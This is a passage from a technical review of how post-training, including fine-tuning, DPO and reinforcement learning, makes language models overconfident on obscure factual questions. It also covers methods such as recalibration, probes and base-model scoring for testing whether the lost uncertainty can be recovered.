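Post-trained models could also have scored lower on accuracy because they learned to decline, since the reply "I'm not sure" gets the same mark as a wrong name. This can't explain much of the rise in confident errors, because human auditors confirmed that nearly all of the sampled ones were factual mistakes.

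### Rare subjects compared with familiar ones

Huang and colleagues report that confident errors on PopQA were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. Subjects at the top of that range aren't very obscure.

The post-trained Mistral-7B was wrong in 20.7% of its confident answers on PopQA and 9.2% on TriviaQA. The other post-trained models were wrong in 9 to 12% of theirs on PopQA and 3 to 5% on TriviaQA. The number of confident errors also grew by a larger factor on PopQA for every pair of base and post-trained models, 28-fold against 21-fold for Mistral-7B. But PopQA was harder for every model, and difficulty alone can produce overconfidence. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with equally hard questions about famous subjects, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to PopQA's rarer subjects.

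Another measurement suggests that the errors on the two sets are of different kinds. For each confident error, Huang and colleagues measured how highly the model ranked the first token of the correct answer. In Mistral-7B, its median rank was 6th on TriviaQA and 42nd on PopQA. The correct answer was often near the top for the better-known subjects in TriviaQA but usually far from it for the obscure ones in PopQA, as one would expect if the model had never learned those facts.

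### How much the chat template contributes

Some of the extra confidence might come from the chat template, so Huang and colleagues counted confident errors with and without it:

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Whether the changed weights account for most of the increase, as they conclude, depends on how the increase is divided. In Llama 3 8B, confident errors rose sixfold with the plain prompt and then almost sixfold again with the template, so in multiplicative terms the two contributed about equally. In absolute terms, only 90 of the 619 additional errors appeared with the plain prompt. That share is about half in Mistral-7B and a third in Qwen3-8B. Even these shares may not be the effect of the weights alone, because the plain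 prompt for the post-trained models also lacked the base prompt's worked examples. The test does show that the problem persists without the template.

These counts don't match the main results either. Mistral-7B has 63 and 1,630 confident errors here but 97 and 1,366 in the main table. Qwen3-8B's increase is tenfold here and 35-fold in the main table. Confident errors increase each time, but the exact multiple for any one model deserves little weight.

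### Asking the same question again

Huang and colleagues found that confident errors often recur when a model is asked the same question again. They drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error. At a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), the same wrong answer persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, but the models mostly switched to other wrong answers. Mistral-7B answered correctly in about 7% of samples at 0.7 and 12% at 1.0.

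These figures cover only errors. Huang and colleagues also tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers still separates right answers from wrong ones. They used semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers vary in meaning and is 0 if they all mean the same thing. They summarised the result with the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones.

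If the AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.51 both cover all the questions, the drop is the study's best evidence that information was lost, because AUROC depends only on ranking and recalibration can't improve a ranking. But the paper reports both numbers in a single sentence, without specifying which answers they cover. Its detailed results for agreement among samples, 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, come from 500 wrong and 500 right answers selected to have confidence of at least 0.95. This selection removes much of the variation that agreement could measure. If the 0.51 comes from a similar group and the 0.78 doesn't, much of the drop may be due to the selection.

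Even among the most confident answers, confidence still gave some information about correctness. In the selected group, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral-7B and 0.723 for Qwen3-8B. When Huang and colleagues took all the answers at 0.95 or above and discarded the least confident fifth, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen3-8B. The gains were modest, and most of the confident errors remained. In a test on Llama 3 8B, five fixes applied at answering time, including a prompt that invited the model to say "I do not know", removed at most 8.3% of the confident errors.

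### One training stage at a time

The developers of Tülu 3 published the model after every stage of post-training, so Huang and colleagues could follow the change in confidence across stages. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, which makes the geometric means comparable.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of answers at 0.95 or above | Share of those that were wrong | First-token entropy |
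|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 7% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 24% | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 852 | 28% | 13% | 1.94 |

First-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, fell at every stage. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly doubled with fine-tuning, rose by half with DPO, and hardly changed in the last stage. So although the last stage added 231 confident errors, it also added confident correct answers in nearly the same proportion as before.

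In a second family, built on an older Mistral-7B, confident errors also jumped with DPO, from 13 after fine-tuning to 655. The 13 was misleadingly low because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences. At a confidence threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, it made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

When Huang and colleagues continued DPO training of one Mistral-7B model on the same preference data, its confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight. The count fell to 2,137 after ten passes, but by then accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 42.9% and ECE had risen from 0.282 to 0.410. A version of DPO that limits how far training can push the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one reduced confident errors by up to 35%.

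*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reached a similar conclusion about DPO. It measured confidence by the agreement among 50 replies to each question, which doesn't depend on answer length. The researchers ran more than 650 such tests on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. One of the factual sets was SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

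Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. But when they reasoned step by step on grade-school maths problems, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even though many individual attempts were wrong. On the two sets of factual questions, no combination of model type and answer style was underconfident overall.

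Both studies found that DPO made confidence substantially less reliable, but they differ on supervised fine-tuning. In the Mistral family that *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* examined stage by stage, the fine-tuned model was much better calibrated than the DPO model. In Tülu 3, fine-tuning had already doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong. The families had different fine-tuning data and the studies used different measures, and either could explain the different results.

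In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during a single reinforcement learning run. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with checkable answers and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of the confidences fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so their typical distance from the mean shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 3.

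Accuracy rose as well, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Ma and colleagues measured the rest with a version of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The nearly constant confidence resembles case A from the Brier score example, but small differences near the top of the scale can still help separate right answers from wrong ones, so the low variance alone doesn't prove that resolution fell.

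The run is limited evidence about rare questions because Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained and the test was in maths, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. The paper is also unclear about which confidence measure it tracked. Its formula for token-based confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which for a long worked solution would usually give a value close to zero, not 0.88.

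### Different measures, different verdicts

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, whose questions aren't especially rare. With the chat template, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220 and the average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232. In every pair, accuracy improved and both calibration measures got worse.

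Gemma 3 4B comes closest to complete confidence collapse. Its post-trained version got 58.1% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.419. Gemma's were 0.421 and 0.416. (The paper describes scoring all four options of each question, but a Brier score this high is possible only if the figures cover the chosen answer alone.)

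Post-training has a less consistent effect on stated confidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When they calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse after post-training in all nine comparisons. When they asked the models for a percentage, ECE improved in six of the nine.

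Post-training can make a model's stated confidence more realistic without making its answers more accurate. On easy science questions, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B both got 82.2% right, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2%, which was far too low, to 90.4%, which was a little too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points. The higher confidence was more realistic only because the questions were easy. On obscure questions that the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 90% would be much worse than stating 49%.

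Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated percentages became less calibrated in all six of their pairs. They asked about all four options, including the three wrong ones, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. Confidence across four options should average 25%, so a general tendency to state high percentages worsens calibration more when the model is asked about every option.

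Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The increase was largest, 27 percentage points on average, when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". It also varied a lot between models; for stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. Each option was presented in turn as the model's answer, so three quarters of the answers that gained confidence were wrong.

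The effect can't simply be added to the loss from post-training, because base models have no assistant role and the experiment compared two framings of the same post-trained model. Still, the experiment suggests that some of the overconfidence users see depends on who appears to have given the answer rather than on what the model has learned about the subject.

### Frontier models

The base versions of closed frontier models aren't public, so outsiders can't compare these models before and after post-training. They can still test the finished models with questions about events after the training cutoff. These questions are out-of-distribution in date, though many concern well-known subjects.

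*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. Five models answered 300 questions that were settled after 1 October 2025, with accuracy between 64% and 69%. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3-235B. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

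The study's best-known figures are less reliable. Nel reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 against 0.120 for Claude, and says that only Claude beat a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. It apparently stated its confidence in its answer, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a large error. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 show the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Claude's answers and percentages mostly agree, so its better score may come partly from following the instruction.

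*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a simpler prompt that asked only for a probability, and tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. All the models forecast the same events, so the uncertainty term is nearly the same for each. On events from mid-2025 onwards, always giving the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11 to 15%. Qwen2.5 32B, at 0.210, wasn't clearly better than the base rate, and the 7B version, at 0.234, was worse. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones.

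The study also gives the three Murphy terms for one Claude Opus model, without saying which version:

| | Events up to the end of 2024 | Events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer events, the forecasts separated outcomes less well but were better calibrated. A model should behave this way when it knows less, and confidence collapse would produce the opposite. But the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences may be partly due to chance. The date boundary is also too early for some models. Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026 according to the paper, and over 40% of its supposedly new questions had been settled by then.

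The answer to a question about a future event is also obviously uncertain, but a question about a minor footballer's birthplace looks just like one about a famous footballer's. Good calibration on future events may therefore not carry over to obscure facts. Neither prediction-market study includes a base model, so they can't show whether post-training improved or damaged these forecasts.

Developers could fill this gap, since they have both versions of their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports they reviewed, but they describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Their review goes only as far as the reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

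Some newer results measure how often a model declines to answer, which is related to confidence but not the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no documents to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined to answer. A model can therefore recall more facts than its rivals and still guess too often, but these rankings don't measure how confident it was when it guessed.

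## Testing whether the lost uncertainty can be recovered

Post-training can make a model sound sure about obscure facts that it gets wrong, but the model may still hold doubt that the usual confidence measure doesn't detect. Testing for it matters because some remedies take much more work than others. If the confidence is only inflated, a lookup table can correct it. If the doubt is detectable only in the model's activations, someone has to build a probe. If it can't be detected at all, the questions have to go to a person or a search engine.

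The test covers one stratum at a time, such as questions about people with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. It requires the base model, the post-trained version, and both models' graded answers to the same questions.

### Accuracy before and after

Suppose the base model gets 150 of 500 rare questions right and the post-trained version gets 165. Both are right on 120 questions, so the base model alone is right on 30 and the post-trained model alone on 45. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a standard error of 2.9 points, because it ignores that the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions.

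If average confidence on those questions rose by 40 points, a gain of at most 6 points can't explain the rise. The remaining possibility is that the base model was badly underconfident, which its reliability diagram would show.

On the questions where both models gave the same answer, accuracy can't have changed, so it can't explain any rise in confidence there.

### Reliability error and resolution

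The researcher next compares the two models' reliability error and resolution, using a bootstrap to put an interval around each difference. For each draw, the researcher picks 500 questions at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates both measures for both models on that draw and records the differences between the models. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences in each measure is the interval for that measure.

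Each draw should take whole questions, with all their answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,000 draws in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, because their ten answers to each question weren't independent. If several questions are about the same footballer, it's safer to draw whole subjects, with all the questions about each one.

Small samples bias expected calibration error (ECE) upward, and a bootstrap doesn't correct this. In one check, Xi and colleagues found that a confidence measure had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500 answers.

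Both terms matter because the most informative confidence measure may be badly calibrated. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) studied which answers a company could act on without human review. It compared several measures on 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of answers each measure could pass with 95% of them correct.

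| Confidence measure | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score, before and after rescaling | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of final-layer activations | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16, then 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13, then 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Separate model built to judge decisions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13, then 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15, then 0.15 | 0% |

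The probe had the highest resolution, but at first its Brier score was no better than always assuming the base rate. Its confidences were too low, partly because of how Alves and Vermeersch had weighted the training examples. After they applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to observed accuracy, the probe's reliability error fell to 0.0001 and its Brier score became the best of all the measures. Selecting by calibration alone would have favored a measure that could pass almost no answers.

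But the study provides little evidence about obscure facts, because about 98% of the answers came from SQuAD, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer. On the 164 questions the model had to answer from memory, the probe did no better than asking the model to judge its own answer, and the sample was too small to show whether either method was better.

### Recalibrating on rare and on familiar questions

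Researchers can test whether recalibration works by splitting the rare stratum in half by subject, fitting the correction on one half and scoring it on the other. They then fit a second correction on familiar questions and score it on the same held-out half.

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits (the raw scores it converts to probabilities) by one number, the temperature. For two options with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 gives 0.81 and 0.19. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted its temperature on 1,000 SimpleQA questions kept separate from the test. Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP diagrams, is more flexible, but like temperature scaling, it can't reverse the order of two confidences.

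A correction fitted on familiar questions often fails on harder ones. Xi and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. This reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions, but average ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274 on three other question sets, where the model was right much less often. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found a similar failure in a Mistral-7B model trained with DPO, which was still overconfident at high confidence levels on unfamiliar data after temperature scaling.

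This can happen even if the confidence is equally informative on both kinds of question. Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever the subject. On familiar questions, where it's right 75% of the time, answers at 0.95 are right 90% of the time:

0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.90

On rare questions, where the model is right 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.43. A table fitted on familiar questions would change 0.95 to 0.90, still 47 points too high, while one fitted on rare questions would correctly change it to 0.43. So when a correction doesn't transfer, that is a reason to grade some rare answers and refit the table, but it isn't evidence that the model's uncertainty is lost.

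If the correction fitted on rare questions also fails, with a Brier score on the other half no better than always giving the stratum's base rate, then that confidence measure has no usable resolution. Müller and colleagues argue that this happens when nearly all the probability is on one token, because the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise. They give this as a reason for not testing other temperatures, but they did not measure it. Researchers can check it by keeping the probabilities at full precision and calculating the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A model whose confidences all lie between 0.990 and 0.999 may still rank its answers well.

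### Asking the base model

If the base model was well calibrated, one option is to have it score the post-trained model's answers. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this. In the first, ReEval, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model reads the question and answer and assigns a probability to each token in the answer. The average of those probabilities is the confidence. The user still sees the post-trained model's answer.

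ReEval requires running a second large model for every answer. The other method, Proj, avoids this by training a single linear layer to convert the post-trained model's final activations into those the base model would have had. The base model's output layer then turns these converted activations into probabilities. Training uses questions and generated answers, but no grades.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ECE first and the Brier score second:

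| Question set | Own token probabilities | Own, temperature-scaled using graded answers | ReEval | Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173, 0.209 | 0.023, 0.170 | 0.031, 0.172 | 0.039, 0.185 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453, 0.388 | 0.046, 0.174 | 0.246, 0.235 | 0.249, 0.236 |
| MMLU | 0.107, 0.215 | 0.031, 0.202 | 0.038, 0.147 | 0.034, 0.150 |

Across three model families and five question sets, ReEval cut average ECE by 56% and Proj by 50%. Proj works from the post-trained model's activations, so its success suggests that they still contain much of the relevant information. When Tan and colleagues trained Proj on one question set and tested it on another, Llama's ECE was on average no worse than when the training and test questions came from the same set. With temperature scaling, it was 0.089 worse.

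But a lower ECE may only mean lower confidence, and the paper gives no resolution figures. The Brier scores still allow a comparison of resolution, because all the methods score the same answers and the uncertainty term is therefore equal. On TriviaQA, temperature scaling and ReEval both left little calibration error and reached almost the same Brier score (0.170 and 0.172), so their resolution must have been similar too. The post-trained model's own probabilities therefore still ranked its answers about as well as the base model did, but were too high. On MMLU, ReEval's much better Brier score suggests that the base model did add information.

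Tan and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate with Proj. A method that lowers every confidence would have the same effect, because fewer answers would pass the threshold. A fair test would compare accuracy when the same number of answers pass.

The approach seems to work less well for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried it on five Qwen3 models, and the base models' confidence did poorly compared with agreement among samples on every question set. This is probably because a base model gives a high probability to any answer that follows a page of reasoning towards it, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

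Another problem arises when the two models disagree. If post-training taught the model a better answer, the base model will give that answer a low probability because it hadn't learned it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed Dual-Align to address this problem in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. On multiple-choice questions where the two models agreed, their intermediate answers were nearly the same, but the post-trained model ended up more confident, which Luo and colleagues call confidence drift. They use the term process drift for what happened where the models disagreed: their predictions separated sharply at one layer.

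Dual-Align looks for one temperature that handles both kinds of drift, by minimising this quantity over a set of ungraded questions:

(1 − *w*) × confidence mismatch + *w* × stability mismatch

The weight *w* is the largest jump, from one layer to the next, in how much the models' predictions differ. When the predictions develop similarly across layers, *w* is near 0 and the method mostly matches the post-trained model's final probabilities to the base model's. As *w* grows, the method gives more priority to matching how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split. This way, when the post-trained model's answer differs from the base model's, its confidence doesn't have to match the low probability the base model gives that answer.

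On MMLU, Dual-Align cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 2.9%. An earlier method that used only the questions on which the models agreed reached 7.8%, and temperature scaling with graded answers reached 1.5%. Both parts of Dual-Align were needed, since matching confidence alone gave 10.3% and matching stability alone gave 6.1%. *SupportCal* (2026) also fits one temperature against the base model without graded answers, but weights some questions more than others.

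### Looking for doubt inside the post-trained model

Checking whether sampled answers agree is the easiest test to add, because it only requires asking the model the same question several times. It may reveal little uncertainty about obscure facts, however. Huang and colleagues found that most of the confident errors recurred on resampling, and they reported that semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC near chance after post-training.

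Probes have done better. Xi and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer would be right from the model's activations just after it finished reasoning and just before it wrote the answer. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with these results for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence: reliability error, resolution | Probe: reliability error, resolution | Highest possible resolution |
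|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.052, 0.059 | 0.001, 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0% | 0.207, 0.023 | 0.009, 0.077 | 0.246 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.297, 0.040 | 0.000, 0.098 | 0.196 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.480, 0.001 | 0.019, 0.004 | 0.061 |

On EntityQuestions, the probe had almost no reliability error and reached half of the highest possible resolution, without any training on that set. The model's stated confidence was far too high and much less informative. The probe had the advantage of learning from graded answers. Isotonic recalibration gave stated confidence the same advantage, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was still only 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the probe.

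Of the four, SimpleQA most resembles a stratum of very hard questions, and the probe nearly failed on it. The probe's Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.061 from assuming a 6.6% chance every time. It still ranked the answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

Xi and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to state what the probe detects. They replaced the confidence in the model's own saved responses with the probe's score and fine-tuned the family's base model on the result, a form of self-distillation. On the three sets other than TriviaQA, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original confidences left ECE at 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. ECE still fell to 0.135 when they started from the post-trained model instead, which shows that post-training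 hadn't destroyed the model's ability to report its uncertainty.

None of these tests measured the base model's uncertainty, so they can't show how much of it post-training removed. To find out, researchers would have to train the same kind of probe on the base and post-trained models. They should also check that the probe does better than a simple table of accuracy by question type.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used a direction found in a base model's activations to change the confidence its post-trained version stated. They computed the direction as the average difference between the base model's activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations raises or lowers the percentage it states. In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the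 base model's direction could move average stated confidence from 87.8% down to 11.4% or up to 95.8%.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the overconfidence may come from the model's stated confidence not reflecting a signal it still has. The transfer result is limited evidence for this. It shows that the direction controlling stated confidence survived post-training, but using it to reduce confidence does so on right and wrong answers alike. In a base version of Qwen2.5-7B, they found that the direction that predicts accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicts stated confidence. Recovering the lost uncertainty depends on the accuracy direction, and they didn't test whether that direction transfers. Researchers could do so by training an accuracy probe on the base model and applying it, unchanged, to the post-trained one.

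Outsiders can't probe the internals of closed models, but they can ask the models different questions. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, rate their answers on several scales from 1 to 10. On average across the models, ratings of how much effort a task took had lower calibration error and higher resolution than ratings of confidence. But on tasks that mainly required recalling a fact, the best predictor of failure was more often a rating of ability or confidence. For obscure facts, "how able are you to answer this?" is therefore probably a better extra question than one about effort.

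The stable errors remain the main evidence against hidden doubt. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues put the options in four orders and selected the questions where the model chose the same wrong answer every time. Average confidence in those answers ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 depending on the measure, and even the probe gave 0.67. These were all wrong answers, so we'd need to know how often the model was right when it gave the same answer in every order and the probe score was similar. Still, a score of 0.67 is unlikely to make anyone check the answer.

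Huang and colleagues examined the intermediate layers of their models and found that confident right and wrong answers formed in much the same way, with the final choice settling only in the last 15% of the layers. They interpreted this as meaning that there was no early warning of a wrong answer. But they looked only at the most likely next word at each layer, and a probe trained to predict correctness might use other information in the same activations.

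### Detecting doubt is easier than finding the answer

If a model names Leeds as a footballer's birthplace and a probe gives that answer a 10% chance of being correct, the low score is a good reason to look it up. But the score doesn't narrow down which other town might be right.

Xi and colleagues measured the difference by drawing 32 answers to each question and choosing the one with the highest probe score. On TriviaQA, the chosen answer was right 77.8% of the time, barely better than the 77.1% from choosing the most common answer, although at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. On SimpleQA, the probe's choice was right 7.4% of the time, although at least one answer was right for 24.6% of the questions. The probe was good at telling which questions the model could answer, but its AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.65.

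A probe can therefore be useful even if it never corrects an error. With the threshold set for 95% accuracy, 43% of the answers that Alves and Vermeersch's probe sent for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Reviewers would have found more than twice as many errors per answer checked as in a random sample.

### Reaching a verdict

Before looking at the results, researchers should decide how large a difference would matter, such as 0.05 in AUROC. Otherwise they can't tell whether there was no loss or the test was too small to detect it. All the evidence in this table comes from a single stratum, and any correction or probe is scored on subjects not used to fit it.

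| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Competence gain | The interval for the gain in accuracy lies above zero, or confidence separates right from wrong answers clearly better than before. Only the part of the rise in confidence that matches this gain counts as earned. |
| Inflated confidence with ranking intact | Reliability error has risen. The interval for the change in AUROC rules out a fall large enough to matter, and recalibration on rare questions brings the Brier score below that of the base rate. |
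| Lost expression with internal doubt intact | The model's usual confidence measure has a clearly lower AUROC than before, and recalibration doesn't help. A probe or agreement among samples still separates right from wrong answers clearly better. |
| No recoverable signal found | No measure beats the base rate after recalibration, including the base model's score. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful amount of resolution, and the same methods do work on familiar questions. |
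| Too few data | The intervals include both no change and a change large enough to matter. |

The fourth verdict uses the word "found" because a better probe might succeed later. If the base model's score is the only measure that works, the doubt can be recovered, but there is no evidence that the post-trained model still has it.

Rare strata often get the fifth verdict, even when they contain many questions. Suppose a model gets 66 of 1,000 questions right. A confidence measure with no information would then have an AUROC between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of such tests. The range is this wide because there are only 66 right answers, so adding questions narrows it only to the extent that it adds right answers.

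A model can show both a competence gain and confidence collapse. Suppose a base model answers 1,000 rare questions. It gives 500 answers with 0.1 confidence and gets 50 right, and gives the other 500 with 0.5 confidence and gets 250 right. After post-training, it gives 500 answers with 0.70 confidence and gets 80 right, and gives the other 500 with 0.95 confidence and gets 320 right. Accuracy has risen from 30% to 40%, which is a competence gain. But average confidence has risen from 0.30 to 0.825, and most of that increase isn't matched by higher accuracy.

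The model's confidence still separates correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as it did before, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.74. Recalibration would change a stated confidence of 0.70 to 0.16 and one of 0.95 to 0.64. This would lower the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.182, well below the 0.24 from always giving the base rate. The developer could therefore keep the more accurate model and correct its confidence on such questions with a two-line table.

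## How training produces unearned confidence, and what counters it

A lookup table corrects confidence after training, but someone has to grade rare answers to build it, and everyone who uses the model has to apply it. Changing the training would avoid both steps, provided the change also works on unfamiliar questions. Base models are usually well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be, so we first explain why.

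### Why text prediction favours calibration

A base model learns by minimising the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20. Like the Brier score, the log loss is strictly proper.

A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to its top answer on each of a set of questions, counting every wording of that answer, but be right on 60% of them. Its average log loss for that answer versus all others would be 0.696 nats. Lowering the top answer's probability to 0.6 and raising the alternatives in proportion would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could achieve this by making the same adjustment whenever its confidence is 0.7, without identifying which questions it gets wrong.

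*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* builds this idea into an argument with three steps, and only the first has a full proof.

1. **Calibration means that no such adjustment is left (proved).** If a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is perfectly calibrated, no adjustment that depends only on the confidence level can lower the loss. The converse also holds, and a second version of the theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated.
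2. **Training leaves no easy improvements unmade (assumed).** An earlier theorem about simpler models gives this partial support, but nobody has proved it for large language models.
3. **The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer (proved in a weaker form).** The theorem shows that a small circuit could make the adjustment, given the model's running estimate of how likely it is to end up at its favourite answer. It doesn't show that training would find that circuit.

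The third step matters because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of its first word, so it must be able to roughly predict its answer before writing it. It usually can for short factual questions, but often can't for maths problems that it works through step by step, and base models were poorly calibrated on those. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's own answers to maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

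The second step is weak for rare questions. Rare facts make up little of the training text, so miscalibration on them alone adds little to the loss, and the model may have to carry over its adjustments from more common questions. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption has to hold separately for each set of test questions. Base models were still well calibrated on SimpleQA, so the adjustments apparently carry over to hard factual questions.

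Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, so it is puzzling that confident errors rise after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues blame training towards one correct answer at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training does the same with every word of text. A more likely cause is that the people or models that write fine-tuning examples usually know the answer, so few of the examples show someone expressing doubt about an obscure fact.

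### Accuracy-only reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the log loss with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

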